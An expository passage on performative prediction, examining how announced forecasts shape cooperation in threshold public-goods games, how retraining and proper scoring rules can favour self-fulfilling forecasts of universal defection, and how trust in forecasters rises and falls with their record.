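When the forecast is that only Tom will cooperate, Tom hears that nobody else will help and gives up, while Ines and Ravi each hear that one more cooperator is needed and decide to cooperate. The forecast is wrong about every member, yet the group succeeds. This group can also succeed with an accurate forecast that two members will cooperate. But a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer that forecast to a forecast of no cooperators, although welfare is 90 points higher with two.

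When trust is incomplete, a forecast of a Nash equilibrium can fail, and a forecast of an outcome that isn't an equilibrium can come true. Suppose that c/r is 0.4 and each member's own expectation is 0.5, so that all three would cooperate without a forecast. If the forecaster announces that nobody will cooperate, each member's chance of being pivotal is 0.5(1 − τ). This exceeds 0.4 when trust, τ, is below 0.2, so all three cooperate and the forecast is wrong, even though it describes an equilibrium. A forecast that all three will cooperate gives the same chance of being pivotal, so it comes true at the same low level of trust, although universal cooperation is not an equilibrium.

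### Three people in a chain

Góis and colleagues also study networks in which each person's group consists of that person and their direct neighbours. One person's choice therefore counts in several groups, which may need different numbers of cooperators.

Suppose Ines is connected to both Tom and Ravi, who are not connected to each other, and the required share T is 2/3. Tom's group is Tom and Ines. Two thirds of two, rounded up, is two, so both must cooperate for the group to succeed. The same is true of Ravi's group. Ines's group contains all three and needs only two cooperators. Tom and Ravi each cooperate if the forecast says Ines will. Ines cooperates if the forecast says exactly one of the other two will.

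| Forecast cooperators | Actual cooperators | Members forecast correctly | Successful groups | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 3 | 0 | 150 |
| Tom | Ines | 1 | 0 | 120 |
| Ines | Tom and Ravi | 0 | 1 | 140 |
| Tom and Ravi | Nobody | 1 | 0 | 150 |
| Ines and Tom | All three | 2 | 3 | 210 |
| All three | Tom and Ravi | 2 | 1 | 140 |

The remaining two forecasts match forecasts in the table with Tom and Ravi swapped. Only the forecast that nobody will cooperate fulfils itself. All three groups succeed only if everyone cooperates, but Ines would then prefer to defect, since her own group succeeds as long as Tom and Ravi cooperate. Her defection would make the other two groups fail.

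The forecaster can still get everyone to cooperate by falsely announcing that Ravi, or Tom, will defect, because Ines then believes that her group needs her. A truthful-sounding forecast that everyone will cooperate is also wrong about just one person, but it leads Ines to defect, and welfare is 140 instead of 210. If members' trust depended on the forecaster's record, the false forecast about Ravi would reduce Ines's trust in the forecaster.

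### When every group can succeed

Góis and colleagues call it full success when every group in the network reaches its required number. They prove that a self-fulfilling forecast of full success exists, provided c is below r, in any of three situations:

- Everyone belongs to the same group. The forecaster can name exactly the required number of cooperators, and nobody gains by departing from the forecast.
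- The required share T is 1. Every group needs all its members, so nobody can leave the work to others, and a forecast that everyone will cooperate comes true.
- T is 0. No group needs any cooperators, so success is automatic.

Each of these conditions is enough on its own, but full success can be self-fulfilling without any of them. If T is 1/2 in the three-person chain, Tom's and Ravi's groups need one cooperator each, and Ines's group needs two. A forecast that Tom and Ravi will cooperate and Ines will defect comes true, and all three groups succeed. Tom and Ravi each cooperate because their own group would fail otherwise, and Ines has no reason to cooperate because her group already has the two cooperators it needs. An accurate forecast can bring full success in this chain when T is 1/2 or 1, but not when it is 2/3.

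In some networks, no yes-or-no forecast, true or false, can bring full success. Góis and colleagues prove this for networks with three features. One person, the hub, has more neighbours than any of the hub's neighbours has. The required share is set so that the hub's group can spare exactly one cooperator. And each of the hub's neighbours has a neighbour whose group is smaller than the hub's.

In a network of seven people, for example, a hub has three neighbours, each of whom has one further neighbour at the edge, and T is 3/4. The hub's group has four members and needs three cooperators. Each neighbour's group has three members and needs all three to cooperate, and each edge member's group has two and needs both. Full success therefore requires all seven people to cooperate.

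The hub cooperates only if exactly one of the three neighbours is forecast to defect. But the edge member next to that neighbour hears the same forecast, concludes that their own group will fail and defects too, so the group does fail. If all three neighbours are instead forecast to cooperate, the hub defects and the neighbours' groups fail.

Five of the seven groups can still succeed under an accurate forecast. The forecaster announces that one neighbour and the edge member beyond it will defect and that the other five people will cooperate. All seven then act as predicted. The two defectors' groups fail, but neither defector could change that alone.

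This obstacle may help explain why few groups succeeded in Góis and colleagues' simulations of 20-person networks when the required share was close to but below 1, even if the forecaster aimed for success. The researchers suggest that some of these networks may have no arrangement in which most groups succeed.

The proof depends on yes-or-no forecasts. In the seven-person network, suppose the forecaster gives one of the hub's neighbours a 0.5 probability of cooperating and announces that everyone else will certainly cooperate. The hub and the edge member next to that neighbour then each have an even chance of being pivotal, so both cooperate if c/r is below 0.5. The other five also cooperate, because they are certain to be pivotal if the forecast is right. All seven groups succeed, although the forecaster gave only an even chance to a neighbour who was certain to cooperate after hearing the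 forecast.

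## What a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy brings about

When several forecasts would be accurate, the one a group ends up with depends on how the forecaster tries to be accurate. A forecaster that ignores its own influence keeps adjusting the forecast to the latest behaviour, while one that allows for its influence can improve its score by making people easier to predict.

### Repeated retraining

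In repeated retraining, the forecaster announces a forecast, observes the behaviour that follows, fits a new forecast to that behaviour and announces it. When fitting the new forecast, the forecaster never accounts for how announcing it will affect behaviour.

In the gift game from the previous section, members with a trust weight of 0.5 give 8 points plus 0.4 times the forecast. A forecast of 12 produces gifts of 12.8. Retraining on those gifts raises the forecast to 12.8, which produces gifts of 13.12, and the next retraining leads to gifts of about 13.25. Each retraining removes 60 per cent of the remaining distance to the accurate forecast of 13.3.

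Perdomo and colleagues (2020) proved that retraining settles in this way under three conditions:

- The loss, which measures the forecaster's error, curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, so each set of data has a single, clearly best model.
- The slope of the loss changes at most β times as fast as the model or the data.
- The data change by at most ε times the change in the model.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining leads from any starting point to a single stable model, which further retraining leaves unchanged. The data caused by any two models differ by at most ε times the distance between the models, and the best models for those data differ by at most β/γ times the difference in the data. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1, so they converge to the same point. For squared error on a single number, β equals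 γ, so a one-point change in the forecast must move the outcome by less than one point. In the gift game, this means that trust times responsiveness must be below 1.

Without any one of these conditions, retraining can fail. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The retrained forecasts then alternate between 1 and 0 forever. In other cases retraining settles, but where it settles depends on the first forecast. When the more responsive group in the gift game fully trusts the forecaster, it gives 5 points less than 1.5 times the forecast. Six rounds of retraining then lead to gifts of 20, the maximum, if the first forecast is 11, and to gifts of 0 if it is 9.

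### Retraining in a threshold game

The collective-risk dilemma violates the third condition, because a tiny change in the forecast can change what the whole group does. In the earlier example, where a group of three needed one cooperator, everyone switches from cooperating to defecting when the common forecast reaches 0.5. No finite ε bounds this jump, and the retrained forecasts again alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

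Perdomo and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that retraining will settle in such a game, but it still may. Góis and colleagues prove that retraining usually settles when everyone belongs to one group, fully trusts the forecaster and needs at least one other cooperator to succeed. However, it nearly always settles on universal defection.

The proof is a counting argument. After the first round, each forecast predicts that members will repeat their last choices. Let k be the number of members forecast to cooperate. Each of these members hears that k − 1 others will cooperate, and everyone else hears that k others will. Members cooperate only if they hear that exactly m − 1 others will.

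If k equals m, the named members hear that m − 1 others will cooperate, so they cooperate, while the rest hear that m will and defect. The forecast comes true, so retraining produces the same forecast again. If k equals m − 1, the named members defect and all the others cooperate. For any other k, nobody hears that exactly m − 1 others will cooperate, so everyone defects. The next forecast is then that nobody will cooperate, which comes true if m is greater than one.

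With ten members and a required number of five, this gives:

| Cooperators in the first forecast | Cooperators in round 1 | Cooperators in round 2 | Cooperators from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the eleven possible starting counts, ten end with no cooperators. If all eleven are equally likely, the group has a 1 in 11 chance of lasting success. For a group of 100 that needs 50 cooperators, the chance is 1 in 101. A high first forecast doesn't help, since a forecast of nine cooperators fails as surely as a forecast of one. Of the ten starts that end in collapse, only a start at four produces a success first.

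For a family of starting distributions that includes the one where every number of cooperators is equally likely, Góis and colleagues prove that the chance of avoiding universal defection falls at least as fast as 1/M, where M is the size of the group. If the forecaster instead tosses a fair coin for each member, the first forecast predicts that exactly five of ten members will cooperate 25 per cent of the time, and that exactly 50 of 100 will cooperate 8 per cent of the time. Universal defection is still the usual result, but the chance of avoiding it falls more slowly as the group grows.

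The theorem also has two exceptions. In a group of nine that needs five cooperators, starting with four leads to five cooperators and lasting success. In a group of eight that needs five, starting with four leads the other four members to cooperate in the next round, and the two halves then alternate forever. The forecaster predicts the total correctly in every round but gets every member's choice wrong. This group is worse off than under universal defection, because four members contribute each round and the group is always one cooperator short of the five it needs.

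### Larger networks

Góis and colleagues also simulated retraining on scale-free networks, in which a few people have many neighbours and most people have few. Members fully trusted the forecaster, and each group needed half of its members to cooperate. For each network size, the researchers averaged the results over five networks, with ten random first forecasts for each. As the networks grew, the share of time that groups had too few cooperators approached 100 per cent.

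Large networks cycled more often than they settled. In a cycle, retraining doesn't even achieve accuracy, because each new forecast is wrong about at least one person.

In a separate set of simulations without retraining, the researchers trained neural networks to make accurate forecasts over games of 20 rounds, in networks of 20 people whose trust started at 0.5 and changed with the forecaster's record. These forecasters also brought about very low cooperation, except when the required share was only 0.2 or 0.3. At those values a group of three needs only one cooperator, so a trusted forecast that everyone will defect would lead people to cooperate, making the forecast wrong. The low cooperation therefore does not depend on retraining or full trust.

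### Does everyone have to respond at once?

In the proof and in the retraining simulations, all members respond to each forecast at the same moment. The theorem depends heavily on this.

Suppose instead that one randomly chosen member of the group of ten reconsiders at a time, and that the forecaster retrains after each choice. If seven members are cooperating, a cooperator who reconsiders hears of six other cooperators and stops cooperating. The number of cooperators falls to six and then to five, where nobody wants to change. Every start from five to ten ends in success. From four, the result depends on who moves first. If one of the six defectors does, that member joins in and the group has its five, but if one of the four cooperators does, that member gives up and the others eventually follow.

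With equally likely starting counts, the chance of lasting success rises from 1 in 11 to 60 per cent. For the group of 100, it rises from 1 in 101 to 51 per cent. So the near-certain collapse applies to groups that hear one forecast and then all decide before seeing anything new, which describes a sealed vote better than a fundraising campaign with a running total.

Mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose all ten members respond at once, and each does the opposite of what they intended 1 per cent of the time. Success requires exactly five cooperators, so a single mistake moves the count to four or six, and the group collapses into universal defection within two rounds. Such a mistake happens in about one round in ten. Leaving universal defection takes five mistakes in the same round, which almost never happens.

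The assumption that members fully trust the forecaster matters less than the assumption that they choose simultaneously. In the group of ten, a member who expects each of the others to cooperate with probability 0.8 would, based only on that expectation, have about a 0.02 chance of being pivotal. When c/r is 0.5, any fixed trust weight above 0.49 leads to the same choices as full trust.

More cautious retraining also ends in universal defection. Suppose the forecaster first announces that all ten members will cooperate, nobody does, and it moves its forecast only halfway towards this result, giving each member a probability of 0.5. Each member's chance of being pivotal is then about 0.25, so nobody cooperates, and the next forecasts are 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that retraining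 settles in a broader class of problems if the forecaster also uses data from earlier rounds. That helps where retraining would otherwise cycle, but here it already settles on universal defection.

### Accurate forecasts without smooth responses

Most work on retraining assumes that people respond smoothly to forecasts. Perdomo showed in 2025 that a forecaster can always find accurate forecasts efficiently, however abruptly people respond. In his example, school counsellors offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, so a small change in a forecast can sharply change a student's prospects.

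Accuracy here means calibration, so when the forecast is 70 per cent, the event happens 70 per cent of the time. The method can also guarantee this within many subgroups chosen in advance. The forecaster starts with an existing algorithm that stays calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. People who react to a forecast can't be harder to predict than such an opponent. The forecaster runs the algorithm for n rounds, keeps the n forecasting rules it produces, and from then on picks one of them at random for each forecast. For many classes of subgroups, the calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as it would if forecasts didn't affect outcomes.

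Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be nearly useless. In his example, an event becomes 1 percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is at most 50 per cent, and 1 point less likely if the forecast is higher, so no single forecast is accurate. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and a number just above it is right on average, but the expected squared error is about 0.25, as bad as any forecasting rule can do here. Always forecasting 0 per cent, or always 100 per cent, would give an expected squared error of only 0.01.

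In the group of three that needs one cooperator, a forecaster who announces 0.49 half the time and 0.5 the other half is also almost right on average. All three members cooperate after the first forecast and none after the second, so each individual forecast is off by about 0.5. Perdomo's result applies directly to a common forecast like this one, but it doesn't cover a list of forecasts for named members, because in his model each outcome depends only on the forecast for that outcome.

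By "undesirable" Perdomo means that the forecasts leave a large error, not that people are worse off. He advises that a good forecaster should steer people towards behaviour it can predict well. In his example, 0 and 100 per cent are equally good by that standard, even if the event is a bankruptcy.

### A forecaster that knows its influence

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their honest probabilities. A common one penalises the squared difference between the forecast ŷ and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability q, the expected penalty is

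(ŷ − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is zero when the forecast is honest. The second part measures how uncertain the event is, and is smallest when q is near 0 or 1. A forecaster without influence over the event can reduce only the first part, but one with influence can also reduce the second by making the outcome more certain, and may accept some inaccuracy to do so.

A biased coin in Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 paper illustrates this. With one choice of numbers, the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2ŷ, where ŷ is the forecast probability of heads. The only accurate forecast is 75 per cent, and its expected penalty is 0.1875. A forecast of 83 per cent raises the true probability to about 77 per cent, so it is wrong by nearly 7 points, but its expected penalty is lower, at about 0.183.

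Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, even when exactly one forecast would be accurate and the forecaster's influence is weak. If the response to the forecast is smooth but otherwise random, the forecast with the best score is almost never accurate, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

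The researchers also found an upper limit on the error. For a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, the error is at most the forecaster's influence (the largest change in the true probability per one-point change in the forecast) times the distance between the forecast and 50 per cent. The error in the coin example equals this limit, since 0.2 times about 33 points is about 6.7 points.

To test more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear responses to forecasts over five outcomes and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. These forecasts were on average 0.10 away from the probabilities they caused, as when, for example, one outcome's probability is 7 percentage points too high and another's is 7 points too low. They were on average 0.15 away from the accurate forecast. These are toy models, and real influence may be weaker or stronger than in a random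 response.

Their example of a bank run has larger stakes. If a newspaper announces a probability ŷ of a run, the true probability becomes

ŷ − 1.5(ŷ − 0.1)(ŷ − 0.6)(ŷ − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are therefore accurate. The 10 and 90 per cent forecasts have the same expected penalty, 0.09, so even a forecaster restricted to accurate forecasts would have no reason to prefer the one that makes a run less likely. Without that restriction, the best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. A run then has a probability of about 95 per cent, and the expected penalty is 0.054, lower than for any reassuring forecast.

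In the threshold game, forecasts of universal defection and of the good equilibrium score equally well only if members are perfectly predictable. Cooperating usually requires doing something, and people sometimes forget. Suppose that in the group of ten, with B = 100, c = 0.2 and r = 0.4, members who mean to cooperate forget 5 per cent of the time, while members who mean to defect always defect. The forecaster can name five cooperators, giving each a probability of 0.95, and those five will mean to cooperate while the other five defect. The group then earns about 815 points on average, compared with 600 under universal defection. But the forecasts for the five cooperators carry some unavoidable error, whereas a forecast of universal defection is exactly right, so a forecaster that maximised its accuracy score would forecast universal defection.

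A forecaster can come to behave like this without anyone intending it. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that an organisation that keeps whichever forecasters score best will tend to keep those whose forecasts happen to make outcomes easier to predict. Repeated retraining avoids this incentive because it holds the latest behaviour fixed while choosing the next forecast, and Oesterheld and colleagues recommend it partly for that reason. But as the group of ten shows, the starting point then determines which accurate forecast the group gets, and most starting points can lead to a bad one.

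### Scoring rules that remove the incentive

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the error as small as desired if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the reward for accuracy must then vary enormously between probabilities. A human forecaster might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

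*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes penalising only an estimate of the squared gap between the forecast ŷ and the probability q that it causes, leaving out q(1 − q), the part that rewards certainty. One way to estimate the squared gap is to make the same forecast to two separate, identical groups. If their outcomes are y₁ and y₂, the product (ŷ − y₁)(ŷ − y₂) averages (ŷ − q)². In the coin example, the honest forecast of 75 per cent would then have the best expected score. However, all accurate forecasts would score equally well, so an accurate forecast of a 90 per cent chance of a bank run would still score as well as an accurate forecast of a 10 per cent chance.

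Another proposal is to make forecasts conditional on how people respond. Boeken and colleagues imagine that a forecast of many Covid cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no action and many cases. Both forecasts are wrong, but the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. This works because the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision. In the collective-risk dilemma, the forecaster has to predict the members' decisions, so conditioning on them would leave nothing to forecast.

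Conditional forecasts also create a new incentive, because the forecaster can influence which condition is met. Hudson takes an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker chooses between two actions. The first has a 50 per cent chance of a good result, and the second has a 25 per cent chance. The forecaster is scored only on the chosen action, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker chooses the first action and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first action has only a 20 per cent chance of success, the decision-maker chooses the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

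Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and subtract the average score of the others from each one's score. A more predictable result then raises all the raw scores equally, so a forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than the others. If both forecasters claim a 20 per cent chance for the first action, either can switch to the true 50 per cent, get that action chosen and expect to outscore the other by 0.22. This assumes that the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action. Hudson proves that under these rules every equilibrium leads to the best action and an honest forecast for it. He also proves that no symmetric scoring rule can do this unless it is zero-sum, meaning that one forecaster's gain is always another's loss.

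In simulations with eight actions and eight outcomes, forecasters trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and results kept improving. The proofs assume that all forecasters know the same true probabilities, and the simulations are small.

Hudson's theorem doesn't cover a group whose own members are the audience, but a simple case suggests what competition could do there. Suppose the ten members each split their trust equally between two forecasters, and the forecaster who is right about more members wins. If both announce universal defection and one then switches to naming five cooperators, each named member has a 0.5 chance of being pivotal. When c/r is 0.4, that chance is enough to persuade the five to cooperate, and the forecaster who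 named them wins, so competition removes the bad equilibrium. When c/r is 0.6, a 0.5 chance is too low to persuade them. If both forecasters name the same five, either can then win by switching to universal defection, so competition removes the good equilibrium.

### Several forecasters that learn from each other's effects

Rival forecasters may have to learn the true probabilities by retraining, while each one's forecasts change the data that the others learn from. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) works out when this process settles. Its reflexivity matrix is a table of how far a change in each forecaster's model can move each forecaster's best next model. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks per round in the long run. If it is below 1, retraining leads all the forecasters to a single stable combination of models.

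Suppose that each one-point change in one polling firm's forecast moves a second firm's next forecast by 1.5 points, and each one-point change in the second firm's forecast moves the first firm's next forecast by 0.5 points. A disturbance that passes through both firms shrinks to 0.75 of its size in two rounds. The spectral radius is the square root of 0.75, about 0.87, so repeated retraining converges even though one effect is greater than 1. An earlier test, which adds the squares of all the effects, does not guarantee convergence here. If the weaker effect rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the spectral radius rises to about 1.1 and disturbances grow.

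Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed noisy examples with a spectral radius above 1 in which the total excess error of any forecasters that rely on their own observations grows in proportion to time. This growth lasts for more rounds the closer the spectral radius is to 1. They don't claim that every system above the threshold behaves this badly. With a single forecaster, their condition becomes the one that Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020.

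The forecasters could restore stability by adding a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference forecast. This weakens every link, but it generally also changes the forecasts that retraining settles on, so they may no longer be accurate. The result also requires smooth responses, so it doesn't cover threshold games. Mahrous and Di Pietro cite a 2026 result by Farina and Perdomo that doesn't require smoothness, but it guarantees only that a random mixture of the forecasters' past models is approximately stable.

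## How trust rises and falls with the forecaster's record

In the model by Góis and colleagues, members' trust depends on the forecaster's record. In other models, members forgive small errors, fix their trust in advance, or run a statistical test on past forecasts.

### The Bayesian update

After each round, a member in the model of Góis and colleagues works out how probable the forecast made the others' actual choices, and how probable the member's own expectation made them. Call these probabilities L(ŷ) and L(α). By Bayes' rule, the member's new trust weight is

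τ·L(ŷ) / [τ·L(ŷ) + (1 − τ)·L(α)].

Suppose Ines starts with a trust weight of 0.5 and expects Tom and Ravi each to cooperate with probability 0.8. The forecaster puts the probability at 0.9 for each, and both cooperate. The probability of this outcome was 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the forecast and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under her own expectation, so her trust rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.64), or about 0.56. If the forecaster instead predicts with certainty that both will defect, and both do, the probabilities are 1 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so her trust rises to 1/(1 + 0.04), or about 0.96.

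| Forecast for Tom and Ravi | What they do | L(ŷ) | L(α) | Ines's new trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 each | Both cooperate | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 each | Only one cooperates | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 1 each | Both cooperate | 1 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1 for Tom, 0 for Ravi | Only Tom cooperates | 1 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 0 each | Both defect | 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 1 each | Only one cooperates | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

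Each round multiplies the odds in the forecaster's favour, τ/(1 − τ), by L(ŷ)/L(α). The modest success in the first row multiplies them by about 1.27, and the correct forecast of two defections multiplies them by 25. A forecaster would need 14 of these modest successes to gain as much as from one correct forecast of two defections. Even a correct forecast, made with certainty, that both will cooperate multiplies the odds by only 1.56, because Ines already thought this likely.

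A forecaster earns the most trust by being right about something surprising, and one who wants to steer the group can exploit this. Members differ in what surprises them. If Ravi expected each of the others to cooperate with probability 0.2, a correct forecast of universal cooperation would multiply by 25 his odds that the forecaster is reliable. In a network, members check the forecast only against their neighbours' choices, so the same forecast can gain trust with some members and lose it with others.

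If a forecaster gives an outcome no chance and it happens, L(ŷ) is zero and so is the member's new trust. One wrong choice among many correct ones is enough. The loss is permanent because the formula multiplies later successes by a trust of zero.

A forecaster can avoid this by never announcing certainty. If it forecasts that Tom and Ravi will each cooperate with probability 0.99, and both do, Ines's trust rises from 0.5 to 0.60, almost as much as after a forecast made with certainty. If only one cooperates, her trust falls to about 0.06, and seven successful forecasts of the same kind bring it back above 0.5.

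### Tolerance for small errors

In the model of Shakarami and colleagues, a car owner's trust rises when the gap between the announced and actual price is smaller than the owner's tolerance, δ, and falls when the gap is larger. The further the gap is from δ in either direction, the faster trust changes. For example, the trust of an owner with a tolerance of 3 cents might change each day by 0.1 × (1 − gap/3), with the gap in cents. Daily gaps of 1.5 cents would then raise trust from 0.5 to 1 in ten days, and one day with a gap of 6 cents would lower it by 0.1.

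Trust recovers more easily under this rule than under the Bayesian one, because an owner whose trust has fallen to zero starts to regain it as soon as the errors are small again. Under this rule, a regulator also gains as much trust by correctly announcing the price everyone expected as by correctly announcing an unusual one.

Shakarami and colleagues assume that ordinary price fluctuations stay within every owner's tolerance, since otherwise even an honest regulator could lose trust. The regulator can use the remaining tolerance to distort its forecasts. If the strictest owner tolerates 3 cents and the price fluctuates by up to 1 cent, the regulator can announce a price almost 2 cents away from the usual one and still gain everyone's trust. A Bayesian owner who expected the usual price would eventually notice the distortion, because that expectation would keep proving more accurate than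 the forecast.

The actual price in this model does not depend on how much the owners charge their cars, so a price forecast cannot be self-fulfilling. A forecast in a group game can be, so a small error may show only that the members followed the forecast.

### Trust fixed in advance

Someone who makes a decision only once may have no record by which to judge the forecaster. Istrate, Bonchiş and Bogdan (2025), in *On multiagent online problems with predictions*, study such a decision. Members of a group each need a resource that costs $1 a day to rent. They can also pledge money towards a group licence that costs B dollars. If the pledges reach B, the resource becomes free for everyone who still needs it. If they fall short, the members keep their money and rent for the day. No member knows how long they will need the resource, but each has a forecast of that and another of the others' pledges.

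Suppose the licence costs $100, nobody else pledges, and a member receives a forecast that they will stay for more than 100 days. The table compares what the member pays with the least they could have paid in hindsight.

| Member's response | Cost ratio if the forecast is right | Worst possible cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge $100 on the first day | 1 | 100 |
| Rent for 50 days, then pledge $100 | 1.5 | About 2.9 |
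| Rent for 100 days, then pledge $100 | 2 | 2 |

The first response is best if the forecast is right, but a member who leaves after one day has paid $100 instead of $1. A member who chooses the last response ignores the forecast and never pays more than twice the minimum. Istrate and colleagues call performance under a perfect forecast "consistency" and performance under the worst possible forecast "robustness". A member chooses between them by setting a trust level from 0 to 1.

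The member's worst case is much worse when the others' pledges change from day to day. Without any reliable forecast, the best plan is to rent on the first day and pledge the full price on the second. This can cost $101 when a $1 pledge on the first day would have completed the licence. A perfect forecast of the member's stay alone doesn't improve this worst case, but perfect forecasts of both the stay and the pledges bring the ratio of the member's cost to the lowest possible cost down to 1.

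Blind trust in both forecasts is dangerous even when one is perfect. A member who knows exactly what the others will pledge, but believes a wrong forecast of their own departure within days, may keep renting for years. In the 2026 version of the paper, Istrate and colleagues therefore give the two forecasts separate trust levels, which limit how far the member relies on each.

Fixed trust suits this game because the members buy the licence only once. In a repeated game, a forecaster would keep all its influence under fixed trust even after a hundred wrong forecasts.

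### What a forecaster can get away with while calibrated

A member can also test whether the forecaster is calibrated, for example by checking that Tom cooperated in about 70 per cent of the rounds in which the forecaster gave him a 70 per cent chance of cooperating. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024), a decision-maker takes forecasts at face value as long as the past record passes this test, and otherwise ignores the forecasts. Trust is therefore either 1 or 0, though a forecaster that fails the test can pass it again later.

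A forecaster can pass the calibration test without knowing anything about the events. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may choose forecasts at random can become as well calibrated as desired on any sequence of events. Passing also does not mean that the forecasts are useful. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who always announces a 50 per cent chance of rain is calibrated, and so is one who announces 100 per cent on every rainy day and 0 per cent on every dry day.

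A well-informed forecaster can use this freedom to withhold information. Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, a calibrated forecaster can merge different true probabilities into one forecast as long as the forecast equals their average. In their example, a financial platform knows each day that the chance of a good market is either 5 or 95 per cent. Users spend more time on the platform when forecasts are vague, so it announces 15 or 85 per cent instead. To stay calibrated, it announces 85 per cent on one in nine of the days when it knows the chance is 5 per cent. It could not stay calibrated if it regularly exaggerated its certainty by announcing 0 or 100 per cent.

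Merging forecasts in this way could deprive a group member of almost all the gain from honest forecasts. Suppose Ines and Tom form a pair that succeeds only if both cooperate, with B = 100, c = 0.3 and r = 0.5. Tom ignores the forecaster and cooperates with probability 0.9 in half of the rounds and 0.2 in the rest. Only the forecaster can tell which rounds are which. Ines cooperates when Tom's chance of cooperating is above 0.6. With honest forecasts, she cooperates in the rounds where his chance is 0.9. Averaged over all rounds, she gains 7.5 points per round compared with never cooperating.

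A forecaster who wants more cooperation can announce 0.61 in all of the good rounds and in about 71 per cent of the bad ones. Tom then cooperates in 61 per cent of the rounds with that forecast, so the forecaster is still calibrated. Ines now cooperates in about 85 per cent of all rounds, but her average gain drops to 0.4 points.

The Bayesian update also would not stop a member whose own expectation never changes from coming to trust a calibrated forecaster that withholds information. In the long run, no fixed expectation gives the actual outcomes a higher average log probability than a calibrated forecast does.

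If the test allows a small error, the forecaster can also exaggerate. Feng and Tang (2025) show in *Persuasive Calibration* that, under such a test, a forecaster whose payoff depends only on the forecast it announces does best by making high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low, while keeping those in the middle accurate.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee a good outcome in a game. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster (2004) have all players respond to the same public forecast. The forecasting rule uses no randomness and passes a weaker version of the calibration test. Over time, the frequencies of the players' choices approach those of a Nash equilibrium or a mixture of several. In the collective-risk dilemma, that equilibrium can be universal defection, so a trusted forecaster can predict defection every round and always be right.

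### Forecasts that cause their own success

Ines, Tom and Ravi again form the three-person chain, with Ines in the middle. The required share is 2/3, c/r is 0.6, and all three start with a trust weight of 0.5 and their own expectation of 0.8. Without a forecaster, Tom and Ravi would cooperate, because each needs only Ines's help and expects it with probability 0.8. Ines would defect, because her chance of being pivotal is 0.32.

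The forecaster announces that everyone will defect. This halves Tom's and Ravi's chances of being pivotal to 0.4, so they both defect, and Ines defects too. Ines sees two defections that she had thought very unlikely, and her trust rises to 0.96. Tom and Ravi see only Ines's choice, and their trust rises to 0.83. If the forecaster had kept the forecast private, it would have been wrong about two of the three people, yet all three now count it as a striking success. Góis and colleagues find that a forecaster aiming only for accuracy would announce universal defection in this chain, and that trust in the forecaster would approach 1.

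King and Mertens point out that self-fulfilling prophecies produce no error signals, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for their results, since nobody has a reason to investigate a forecast that came true.

The sociologist Richard Henshel described how such successes can build on each other. If election polls sway voters towards the predicted winner, the polls become more accurate, the pollster's credibility grows, and the next poll sways more voters. Henshel called this a "prestige loop", and *Social Predictions, Institutional Design and Prestige Loops* (Aligica, 2009) treats it as the key concept of his work on public predictions.

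The earlier gift game, in which members give 12 − 8τ + 0.8τŷ points, shows how such a loop can start. Suppose the forecaster knows nothing about the members and predicts a gift of 20 points in every round, so that members give 12 + 8τ points. Suppose also that their trust, τ, rises when the forecast was closer to the actual gifts than their own expectation of 10, and falls when it was further away.

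| Trust weight | Actual gift | Error of the forecast | Error of members' own expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.375 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

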